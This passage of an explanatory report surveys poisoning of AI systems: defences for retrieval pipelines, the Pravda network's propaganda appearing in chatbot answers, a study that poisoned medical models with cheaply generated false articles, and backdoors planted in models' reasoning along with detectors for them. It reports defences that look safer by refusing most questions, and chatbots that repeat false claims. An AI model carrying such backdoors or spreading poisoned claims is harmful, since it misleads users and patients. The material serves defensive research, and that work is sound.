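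The second method is meant for longer texts. At each step, the model predicts the next token separately from each passage, and the program adds up the probabilities. Each passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, which limits its influence. If the leading token is not far enough ahead, the program can fall back on the token the model would choose without any passages. That choice depends on the model's own training, so it offers little protection if the training data was poisoned. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, while the keyword method works with any model that returns text.

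Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten web pages per question, one of which the attacker controlled. Whatever the malicious page contained, they could guarantee a correct answer in 69 to 71 per cent of cases for multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 per cent for short written answers. The defence did much better than its guarantee against the attacks they ran, and the attacker's answer appeared at most 15 per cent of the time. They could not guarantee any correct answers when five of the ten pages were malicious.

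On clean questions, the loss of accuracy was usually small. The largest drop in the question-answering tests was from 69 to 62 per cent with the token method, while the keyword method scored 71 per cent on the same questions. Giving the model three passages at a time removed the seven-point loss but weakened the guarantee. Losses were greater on longer texts. Short biographies, scored out of 100 by another language model, lost between 1.2 and 15 points, depending on the method and settings.

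These tests used small models from 2023 and samples of 100 questions or fewer, so the percentages could differ for current systems. The arithmetic of the vote does not depend on the model, but it assumes that the model has not been poisoned. If it has been, a trigger in the question could corrupt all ten answers, because the same weights produce each answer and the model sees the trigger every time.

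### Newer defences, and refusals that look like protection

Several later defences also compare passages. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for the largest set of passages that do not contradict one another, breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked passages, and has the model answer from that set. TrustRAG, also summarised in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, groups similar passages to find suspicious clusters, then has the model resolve conflicts between the documents and its own knowledge. That last step again depends on clean training data.

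*Cordon-MAS* controls which information can pass from one part of the system to another, and it declines to answer when too little evidence passes its checks. Attacks on it succeeded 2.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 14.3 per cent for RobustRAG and 27.5 per cent for an undefended system. The trade-off was that it answered only 60 per cent of clean questions.

How much it matters that 40 per cent of clean questions went unanswered depends on whether the undefended system would have got them right. *Cordon-MAS* was right on 78 to 86 per cent of the questions it answered, or 47 to 52 per cent of all clean questions. The undefended system answered everything but was wrong 47 per cent of the time. If both figures refer to the same questions, the defence gave slightly fewer correct answers than the undefended system's 53 per cent, and far fewer wrong ones (8 to 13 per cent, against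 47). An engineer who can look up the valve pressure another way would probably accept that trade-off.

In other cases, refusals make a defence look much better than it is. One defence in He's experiment used a second model to check each sentence of an answer against the source it cited. The attack success rate fell from 15.7 to 4.6 per cent, but the system refused 72 per cent of the questions the attacker had targeted. On questions that nobody had attacked, accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent. The checker found no contradictions in the main tests, and the system withheld answers only because the checker could not confirm them.

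A low attack success rate can hide new errors as well as refusals. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poison and with and without each defence. Some defences stopped some attacks but made the system give the attacker's answer in cases where it would not have without the defence. The ranking of the defences also changed with the criteria for counting a success. To avoid protection by refusal, *PRA-RAG* (2026) minimises attack success only among settings that keep accuracy above a chosen level.

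Results can also depend on the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* lists a study by Leong, who ran 360 tests on nine models. A defence called Memory Sandbox cut attack success to zero for eight of them, but attacks through retrieved documents succeeded every time on the ninth. A company should therefore test a defence on the model it uses. It should count wrong answers and refusals on ordinary questions as well as successful attacks.

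### Controlling what enters the store

The most effective defence in He's experiment kept a manifest, a list of approved documents with a hash of each, and filtered out passages from any document not on it. It did not examine what the documents said. On the targeted questions, accuracy rose from 42 to 86 per cent with no refusals, and the attack success rate fell to 2.3 per cent. Accuracy on clean questions did not fall in this configuration, but another setting of the same filter lowered it by 32 points.

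The filter did so well partly because all the planted documents were outside the manifest. If somebody had tampered with the boiler manual before the company approved it, the filter would have let it through, since a hash detects only later changes. The company needs someone who knows the product to check each manual before it is approved, or at least the figures that safety depends on.

It can also restrict who may change the store. Engineers need to read the manuals, but only the publishing team needs permission to add or replace them. He recommends admitting documents, including official amendments, only through a logged process that identifies the person responsible and runs before the system indexes the text. The chatbot's account should not have write access either, so that an attacker who takes control of the chatbot cannot use it to plant documents. A system that also searches the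 open web has no such control over the pages it retrieves, and the next section describes what can enter that way.

OWASP's advice to compare successive versions suits manuals well, because a program can list every difference between a new edition and the previous one. A reviewer might overlook one wrong number in 80 pages, but is much more likely to notice a change from 3 bar to 6 bar in that list, especially if no engineer requested it. If a bad edition still gets through, the company can restore the previous one and use the retrieval log to find the affected answers.

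The company should label every passage with its product, edition and date, and show those labels with each answer. The program can then search only the current manual for the boiler in question, which would also have kept the larger boiler's 6 bar figure out of the vote. Labels also help against false amendments if the publishing process assigns them. A passage that merely claims to replace an older rule should not count as a new edition. Storing the labels is not enough, since the system in He's experiment failed to name the document in force on both questions that tested for it.

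Deleting a document has to include deleting everything the system made from it. The software He tested, LightRAG, also builds a graph of the things the documents mention and how they are related, with short descriptions. These descriptions had no record of their source, and the filter did not check them. In a test with a genuine amendment that was missing from the manifest, the filter blocked the amendment's passages, but its wording still reached the model through the graph in 14 of the 16 questions for which the researcher could trace it. A false valve pressure could survive this way after the company had deleted the manual, so the company would also have to rebuild the graph and clear any saved summaries and answers.

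## The Pravda network: propaganda that reaches chatbots through search or training

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda, is the best-known test of what chatbots pick up from the open web. Its articles could affect a chatbot's answers through search, when the chatbot retrieves them to answer a user's question, or through training, if the developer's web data included them.

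The Pravda network started in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By early 2025 it had about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The French agency Viginum found that TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea, administers the network. The sites copy all their content from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin accounts.

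### Is the network written for machines?

The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in February 2025 that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours. The often-repeated figure of 3.6 million articles a year is extrapolated from that sample. Few people read them. NewsGuard reports that one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the American Sunlight Project says it inferred that the main audience was software because the pages were so awkward for people to use. It named the tactic "LLM grooming", but its article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers more cautiously to a "potential intent".

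Low readership is weak evidence of that intent, because copying articles automatically takes little effort and the operators may mainly want to show large numbers to whoever pays them. The evidence about another Russian operation is more direct. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* relays Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor, to build reference websites for AI developers to collect as training data. Viginum's findings about Pravda point more towards search, since the network uses search engine optimisation to move its pages up the list of results.

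### Why the audits of 2025 disagree

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the claim, 48.22 per cent refuted it and the rest did neither. Six of the ten chatbots repeated as fact the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, when NewsGuard asked why he had done so.

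Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to one of the network's false stories. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 did so without such a link. Two of the chatbots don't cite sources, which explains some of these answers. The other chatbots may have relied on different websites or their training, or accepted the premise of a leading question.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much lower rates than NewsGuard had. On 22 April 2025, seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 questions, eight times each, half from Manchester and half from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

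They attribute the links to data voids, subjects with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever else there is. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard and drew 14 of the links. Another five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia, and drew the other 20. The three questions about claims that the press had widely debunked drew none.

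Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a propagandist, and it counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot added a warning. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts. In their test, the neutral question of whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social produced no Pravda links, according to the appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025).

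A third audit also found that the wording of questions mattered. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 15 questions about the war in each of five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions and 24 per cent of answers to questions that demanded material for a pro-Russian view. Such sources appeared in 18 per cent of the 300 answers overall, but only two links led to the Pravda network. These figures count every answer in which such a source appeared, whether or not the answer endorsed the source's claims.

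Alyukov and colleagues treat grooming and data voids as rival explanations, and argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links on all kinds of questions. But a propagandist can also succeed by filling gaps that reliable publishers have left, and the researchers acknowledge that someone may create such gaps on purpose. Their results are good evidence that few people would come across this propaganda by accident, but much weaker evidence about why the sites exist.

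### What researchers measured in 2026

NewsGuard continued its audits using false claims from all sources. Leading chatbots repeated 18 per cent of the claims in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28 per cent for January 2026. The claims tested change with the news, so some of the changes in the rate may come from differences in the questions.

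Three other tests focused on state propaganda. NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR ran one in July, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The British think tank Demos ran another, using claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports the results. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) commissioned a test of data voids and published it as *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

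| Test | Models | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard, July | Six chatbots with web access | 30, on 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025 | About three quarters debunked |
| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien, July | Five, from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral | On 50 claims from ten articles, in three languages | 16.6% endorsed the claims or treated them as legitimate; 52% rejected them |
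| GDI, October | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | On claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |

GDI's rates are so high partly because it chose subjects on which a search would find little except Russian sources, and because it counted answers that repeated a claim even if they then questioned it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48 per cent, or about 20 and 34 per cent of all their answers on contested or false claims. The answers also varied when the same question was repeated. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, the replies ranged from a plain yes to saying there was no evidence for it.

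The Demos results may be weak evidence about the chatbots most people use. OpenAI told Euronews that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and was available only to developers.

In 2026, journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found the Pravda network among the sources for only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The American Sunlight Project nevertheless estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. This estimate is very rough because the project began by multiplying each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, then treated that number of people as a number of monthly visits.

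### Telling search from training

An auditor can ask a model the same questions with and without search. Without search, the model can draw only on its weights and the question. Suppose it repeats 30 of 100 false claims with search and 12 without. Search is then the likely source of most of the false answers, but the remaining 12 don't prove that the model learned propaganda in training, because models also accept false premises that were absent from their training data. The auditor needs a control, such as 100 similar claims that nobody has ever published. If the model accepts 10 of those, the difference is only two claims, which could be due to chance.

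NewsGuard, Alyukov and colleagues, ISD and NPR tested chatbots much as ordinary users would, and they report no comparison of a model's answers with and without search. Customers using a provider's developer interface can often make this comparison, because search is usually an optional tool there.

Citations are easier to collect but less reliable as evidence. A link to a Pravda page shows that the chatbot's search found the page, but the answer may rest on something else. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. A missing link is also weak evidence that the chatbot did not use a Pravda page. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

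The date of a claim can sometimes show whether a chatbot got it from search or training, because a model cannot have learned in training about a claim that first appeared after its training data ended. One of the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its report two weeks later, on 6 March. Russia's defence ministry announced the capture of Volnoye on 19 July 2026, and Mistral's answers described the situation "as of August 2026". In both cases the claim almost certainly came through search. The date doesn't help with older claims, which could have come from either source.

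The best evidence about training comes from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which searched Common Crawl for the network's pages. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 articles from the English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. If those 40,000 passed a developer's filters at the same rate as the ordinary pages in Graf and colleagues' experiment, 7.2 per cent, about 2,900 would remain.

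DFRLab compares such numbers with the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor. That comparison is weak because Pravda's articles, unlike a backdoor's trigger, compete with much other writing about the same war, except in data voids, where little else has been written.

DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with open weights, had learned propaganda by giving it the opening sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model completed, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

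The RT result is strong evidence that the text was in Meta's training data, but it does not show that a finished chatbot would present the story as true. The failure with the other site is harder to interpret, since a model can train on a page without being able to recite it. DFRLab could not run a meaningful test on Pravda because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. It is still unknown whether current models have learned anything from Pravda in training, though several audits have found chatbots retrieving its articles.

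A model's political orientation cannot replace such a test. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared open-weight models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users. When the questions were in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model was the least resistant to Russian disinformation, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly.

### What a block can remove

Whoever runs the search can exclude a domain immediately. In GDI's test on Claude, excluding 191 sites cut the number of answers with those sites in the search results from 30 of 34 to 1. But Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to show that the exclusions affected its answers.

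Blocking Pravda's domains leaves its claims available elsewhere, because the network copies its material and the originals stay online. NewsGuard also notes that the network keeps adding domains. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. It is doubtful that Copilot had stopped, since it produced almost all the Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues collected in April. ISD found ChatGPT citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda pages as sources, which can also launder the material.

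In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) measured how much propaganda a blocklist misses. Trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda domains missed most of the marked results, because many were on mainstream sites. Language models that read the text did better, but the smaller ones often mistook an article about a narrative for one that endorsed it.

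A chatbot can also tell the user how thin the evidence is. Claude did this for Volnoye, adding that every report it had found traced back to Russian state media. The warning has to come early to be useful, but in NPR's test, the first caveat about one false story appeared in the sixth paragraph of Meta AI's answer. Voting over retrieved passages would not help, because most pages in a data void are false. Publishing reliable pages on neglected subjects would help, and Alyukov and colleagues recommend supporting the journalists and researchers who could write them.

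None of this affects text that a model has already learned. DFRLab writes that the only remedy is to retrain the model in full. That may be too pessimistic if the model has only picked up a general slant, because fine-tuning on clean data removed most of such a slant in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

The developer can remove the sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a training pipeline that excludes domains under EU sanctions, including, by its account, the Pravda network. The model's developers believe they are the first to filter out Russian state propaganda in this way. Other developers may have done so without publishing it.

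In their replies about Pravda, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose whether its pages were in their training data. Meta told NPR that its protections include "filtering the data the model learns from", without naming any sites. Microsoft said that its answers were grounded in search results. OpenAI pointed to its published rules, under which the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources, and Anthropic said that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed. A customer could test for memorised articles as DFRLab did, but that method needs a model that has only been pretrained. The chat models that customers normally get have had further training that hides what such a test would reveal.

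## A poisoned medical model: checking answers against references and by reflection

A customer who cannot find out what a model learned in training can still check its answers before anyone acts on them. Medicine is a good field for testing such checks because databases hold a great deal of accepted medical knowledge and a false answer can injure a patient. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) trained models on false medical articles, tried three ways of repairing the models, and built a program that compares answers with a database of medical facts.

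### Training models on false articles

The New York University researchers used the Pile as their training text. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write 5,000 articles contradicting accepted practice for each topic they attacked, and kept the other topics as controls. A set of 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, cost less than $100.

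They then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters. One was trained only on ordinary text. In the other six, false articles about one of the fields made up 0.5 or 1 per cent of the training tokens. These are shares of all tokens, according to the paper's supplement, though TechSpot describes them as shares of the text about the field. Each model trained on 31.4 billion tokens, so the 0.5 per cent share came to 157 million tokens, enough to repeat a set of 50,000 articles about five times. The team also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, using much smaller shares of poison. The researchers poisoned only models they had trained themselves, although NYU Langone, their own institution, writes that they injected misinformation into models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

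To measure harm, the researchers had poisoned and clean models continue short openings, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment" or "risks". Reviewers then read hundreds of the resulting passages and judged which ones could do harm.

### More harmful answers, unchanged test scores

The poisoned models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and, TechSpot reports, more harmful text on other medical subjects. For vaccines, the researchers reduced the share of poisoned data to find the smallest amount that still had a significant effect. In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes their finding that replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001 per cent, led to a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

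The increase must be in percentage points, because reviewers would have had to read tens of thousands of passages to detect a relative increase of 4.8 per cent (for example, from 6.9 to 7.2 per cent of passages). TechSpot gives this model's rate as over 7 per cent, so the clean model's was probably between 2 and 3 per cent. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a P value of 0.038. If the poison had no effect, a difference this large would still occur in about 1 in 26 experiments, so the result for the smallest dose is far from certain.

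The researchers estimate that the same attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This assumes the effect depends on the share of poisoned text. If it depended on the number of documents, as Souly and colleagues found for their gibberish backdoor, 2,000 might be enough. The share seems the better guide here because the model also learns from other writing about vaccines, which can offset false claims, just as other writing about the war can offset Pravda's articles.

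The poisoned models matched clean ones on five medical benchmarks, which included 1,273 questions in the style of US licensing exams and 4,183 from Indian medical entrance exams. Models this small probably do little better than guessing on such questions, so their scores have little room to fall. But small size cannot fully explain the result, because OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o also kept similar scores after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data, according to *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*.

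### Three attempted repairs

Alber and colleagues tried prompting, retrieval and further fine-tuning, and none of them significantly reduced the harmful output. They instructed the model in the prompt to keep to evidence-based medicine and avoid dangerous answers. For retrieval, they searched 23.5 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of medical research, and added the closest match to the start of each prompt. They also fine-tuned the model on 16,407 medical questions and answers, making ten passes through the set.

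These tests could easily have missed a real effect, so the lack of significance doesn't show that there was none. The team tested prompting and retrieval on the model with 0.001 per cent poison, whose excess of harmful passages was only 4.8 points and had barely reached significance. If reviewers read as many passages as before, even a repair that removed the whole excess would have produced a significant result only 55 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers calculated their P value. The tests would have missed a repair that removed half of the excess about three times in four.

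Retrieval was also at a disadvantage because the models could only continue text, and nobody had trained them to follow instructions or to answer from documents. The researchers say that results may differ for models with such training. Each prompt included only one abstract, and the search returned only nine different abstracts in total. An abstract about a vaccine may not mention the false claim, let alone correct it. It is therefore still unclear whether correct passages can override a falsehood that a current chatbot learned in training.

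Fine-tuning appears to have worked less well here than it did for Graf and colleagues, who removed most of a planted preference with clean conversations. The team fine-tuned a model with 0.1 per cent poison, a hundred times the smallest dose. Medical questions and answers may also fail to correct many of the planted claims, because a dataset can include correct facts about diabetes without mentioning the vaccine that the attacker lied about.

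### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

The researchers' own defence leaves the poisoned model unchanged and checks the model's output, passage by passage, against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache".

GPT-4 first extracts the passage's medical claims as triplets, leaving out any that are too vague. An embedding model trained on PubMed searches then finds the closest concepts and relations in the graph, so that the program compares a claim about "lung cancer" with entries for "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains an exact match for a term, the program ignores approximate matches. It then looks for the combination of matched terms in the graph and, if it is missing, treats the claim as false and flags it as potentially harmful.

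Negative statements need separate treatment because a graph mostly lists relations that exist. The paper's example is the correct statement that aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain). The program matches it to "aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke", finds no such entry, and would normally return "false". But a language tool has detected the word "not", so the program reverses the result and accepts the statement.

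The choice of graph matters greatly. The researchers used BIOS, which others had compiled automatically from PubMed articles, and reduced it to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. They also tried the UMLS, a US government resource that links medical vocabularies. It has many synonyms but so few other relations that no path leads from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

According to NYU Langone, the check works in near-real time, on consumer-grade hardware and with any model. That hardware can be enough only for the lookup, because GPT-4, which extracts the claims, runs on OpenAI's servers.

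### What the figures mean for 1,000 answers

Precision (P) is the share of flagged passages that are harmful. Recall (R), or sensitivity, is the share of harmful passages that the check flags. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). For whole passages, Alber and colleagues report a precision of 80.3 per cent, a recall of 91.9 and an F1 of 85.7. A review by Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, gives the precision as 81.3 per cent, which would make the F1 86.3. The wrong number is probably a copying error, since 81.3 per cent is Alber and colleagues' recall for single claims.

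Precision depends on how common harmful passages are, and they were very common in this test. The paper also gives an accuracy of 78.1 per cent, which makes it possible to work out how common. Let h be the harmful share. The check missed 8.1 per cent of harmful passages, or 0.081h. For every 80.3 correct flags it raised 19.7 false ones, so false flags came to 0.919h × 19.7/80.3, or 0.225h. These two kinds of error add up to 21.9 per cent of all passages:

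0.081h + 0.225h = 0.219, so h ≈ 0.715

About 71 per cent of the passages were harmful, and the check flagged about 56 per cent of the harmless ones (0.225 × 0.715 / 0.285). The same calculation on the UMLS results also gives a harmful share of about 71 per cent, which suggests the method is sound.

On such a mix, a program that flagged every passage would have an F1 of 83.4. The knowledge graph's 85.7 is only slightly better, and the UMLS version's 81.8 is worse.

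The table applies the recall and the false-alarm rate to 1,000 answers. The middle row uses the 7 per cent harm rate of the model trained with the smallest dose of vaccine misinformation. The calculation assumes that both rates would stay the same on a different mix of answers, which nobody has tested.

| Harmful answers in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
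|---|---|---|---|---|
| 715 (as in the test) | 657 | 58 | 161 | 80% |
| 70 | 64 | 6 | 525 | 11% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 559 | 2% |

If 7 per cent of answers were harmful, a clinic that withheld every flagged answer would withhold 589 of 1,000. Of the 411 it still showed, 6 would be harmful, or 1.4 per cent. Withholding more than half of the answers would therefore cut the risk per answer shown to a fifth. If doctors reviewed the flagged answers instead, about eight in nine would be harmless, and the doctors might soon stop reading them carefully.

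In a simulation with 100,000 claims, either copied from the graph or scrambled to make them false, the lookup was right 99.4 per cent of the time. The false alarms on real passages must therefore come mostly from poorly extracted claims and from true facts that the graph lacks.

### True claims that the graph lacks

A claim can be missing from the graph because it is false, because nobody has studied it, or because it is too new, and the program treats all three cases alike. About 48 per cent of the harmless single claims it examined had no match, a false-alarm rate calculated in the same way as for passages. Longer answers would probably be wrongly flagged more often, since each additional claim could raise a false alarm.

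The rule for denials makes this worse for new discoveries. Suppose researchers find that an old drug works against a second disease, but the graph does not yet record it. The program would flag an answer that correctly recommends the drug for that disease, but accept one that says the drug does not work. An attacker who wanted to discourage people from using a new treatment would get past the check until the graph was updated.

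A better design would label each claim as supported, contradicted or unknown. The researchers had some of what this requires in an optional part of their program, which used a list of pairs of relations that should not both hold, for example that a drug treats a condition and that the condition is a reason not to give it. They left this part out of the main experiments because writing such rules by hand would be impractical for a graph with many kinds of relation. With such rules, a clinic could block contradicted claims and either show unknown ones with a warning or send them to a person who can look for recent research.

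Many dangerous errors do not fit into a triplet. "Drug A / may treat / disease B" leaves out the dose, the patient's age and the stage of the disease. If a poisoned model recommended ten times the right dose, the program would not flag the answer, because the drug and the disease would still be correctly linked. It would also miss a passage that only hints that a vaccine is dangerous, because the extraction step drops vague statements.

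The reference can be wrong too. BIOS came from PubMed, and TechSpot notes that the medical literature still contains outdated treatments. An attacker may also be able to change a graph that a program builds from documents. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), researchers altered 48 of the 94,496 words in a collection, and the question-answering system built on the resulting graph gave the answers they wanted to 93.1 per cent of targeted questions. With another method, changing 60 of 134,072 words lowered accuracy from 95 to 50 per cent. The maintainers of a medical graph therefore need the same controls over changes as the owner of a document store.

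Despite these weaknesses, a hospital could still use the graph by restricting the check to a small area where it has complete, current records, such as which common drugs must not be taken together. A missing entry there would be much more informative than in a general graph. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends knowledge bases as one of several layers of protection, along with tests for planted misinformation.

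### Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer

Checking answers by reflection needs no database. In *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) designed an early version for customers who can only send queries. They argued that a backdoor teaches a model a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's answer. If the model must work through the question step by step, its reasoning may lead to the right answer while the shortcut still produces the wrong one.

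The customer adds a worked example to the prompt. In it, a model restates a question, considers each possible answer, and then chooses one. The model under test answers in the same form. The customer or another model then checks whether the reasoning contradicts the final answer, and whether that answer contradicts the one the model gave without reasoning. In one case, the question was what an observer can estimate from an object's true and apparent brightness. The model's reasoning pointed to distance, which is correct, but its final answer was size, the option the attacker had chosen.

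Li and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, it detected 86 to 95 per cent of the triggered questions put to GPT-4. It also flagged 3 to 19 per cent of ordinary questions in three of the sets, and 57 per cent in the fourth, which consists of arithmetic problems. Reasoning often changes a model's answer legitimately, but the method counts that change as a sign of attack. Since triggers are rare in practice, nearly all alarms would be false.

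Plain reflection, without the worked example, detected only 43 and 35 per cent of triggered questions in two of the sets, compared with 92 and 95 per cent for Chain-of-Scrutiny. The paper reports all four figures for GPT-4o, but the Chain-of-Scrutiny figures are identical to the ones it reports for GPT-4, so it may have compared the two methods on different models.

The researchers created all of these backdoors by hiding instructions in the prompt. They did not change the weights, so the model's correct knowledge was intact and it could still reason its way to the right answers. They say that training-set poisoning remains to be tested. Alber and colleagues' models had learned falsehoods as facts. Such a model might reason that a vaccine causes a certain disease, that the user has asked about the vaccine's risks, and that the answer should therefore include the disease. Each step follows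 from the one before, so the reasoning contains no contradiction to find.

### Backdoors inside the reasoning

Attackers can also put the false step into the reasoning itself. For example, the model solves an arithmetic problem correctly, then multiplies the result by some number and gives the product as its answer. When Li and colleagues tried a version of this attack, their detection rate for GPT-4o fell to 77 per cent on word problems and 52 per cent on a simple task with letters.

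Later results were worse. *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) compared defences on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weights model from OpenAI. Without a defence, the model included the attacker's step in 87 to 90 per cent of triggered answers, depending on the question set. With Chain-of-Scrutiny the rate was still 60 to 64 per cent, because the false step and the final answer agreed. Another defence, which shuffles the words and steps, reduced the rate to between 2 and 6 per cent, but the model then answered only 21 to 46 per cent of ordinary questions correctly.

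Truong and Le's own defence trains the model to look for triggers. A clean second model writes examples in which the question contains an odd phrase or the prompt contains a corrupted demonstration, and the answer points out the trigger and disregards it. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on these examples, mixed with ordinary ones. After this step alone, the model wrongly flagged 13.4 per cent of clean questions. A round of DPO, with false alarms marked as the worse answers, cut this to 1 per cent. About 1,000 examples were enough.

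With this training, the attacker's step appeared in less than 1 per cent of triggered answers. The defence also worked on backdoors that the researchers had planted in the weights by fine-tuning, which had made GPT-OSS-20B include the step in 98 per cent of triggered answers. But it did not fully restore accuracy. On one set of mathematical problems, the defended model answered 72 per cent of triggered questions correctly, while the original model had scored 94 per cent on clean ones. Most of the loss came from the attack, since the poisoned model without the defence scored only 74 per cent even on clean questions.

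The results may not carry over to unfamiliar triggers. Truong and Le write that they tested the defence on triggers absent from its training data, but both test triggers appear as examples in their description of the training set. They acknowledge that the method looks for abnormal phrases and does not cover triggers that consist of a topic or an intention. It would probably not flag the file path in Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor or the politician's name in the Phantom Transfer experiments as abnormal. The defence also requires access to the model's weights, so only the provider of a closed model can use it.

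Truong and Le mention one other defence designed for reasoning, *Thought Purity* from 2025, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to detect corrupted demonstrations in its prompt. They say it does not extend to backdoors planted through fine-tuning.

### When the checker has the same poisoned weights

The main objection to reflection is that a model may accept a falsehood it learned in training. How much this matters depends on how many errors the model and its checker share. Suppose a model gives 100 false answers, 80 from poisoned training and 20 from ordinary slips. If a checker with clean, unrelated training misses 10 per cent of the false answers, 10 get through. If the model checks itself and misses 10 per cent of the slips but 95 per cent of the answers from poisoned training, 0.95 × 80 + 0.10 × 20 = 78 get through, nearly eight times as many.

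If s is the share of false answers whose cause the checker shares, the share it misses is

0.95s + 0.10(1 − s)

The two miss rates are invented, but the calculation shows how an ordinary test of the checker could mislead. A developer who tested the checker only on slips would measure a miss rate of 10 per cent and wrongly conclude that it catches nine in ten errors of every kind. Asking the same model to check again would not help much, because it would mostly miss the same answers.

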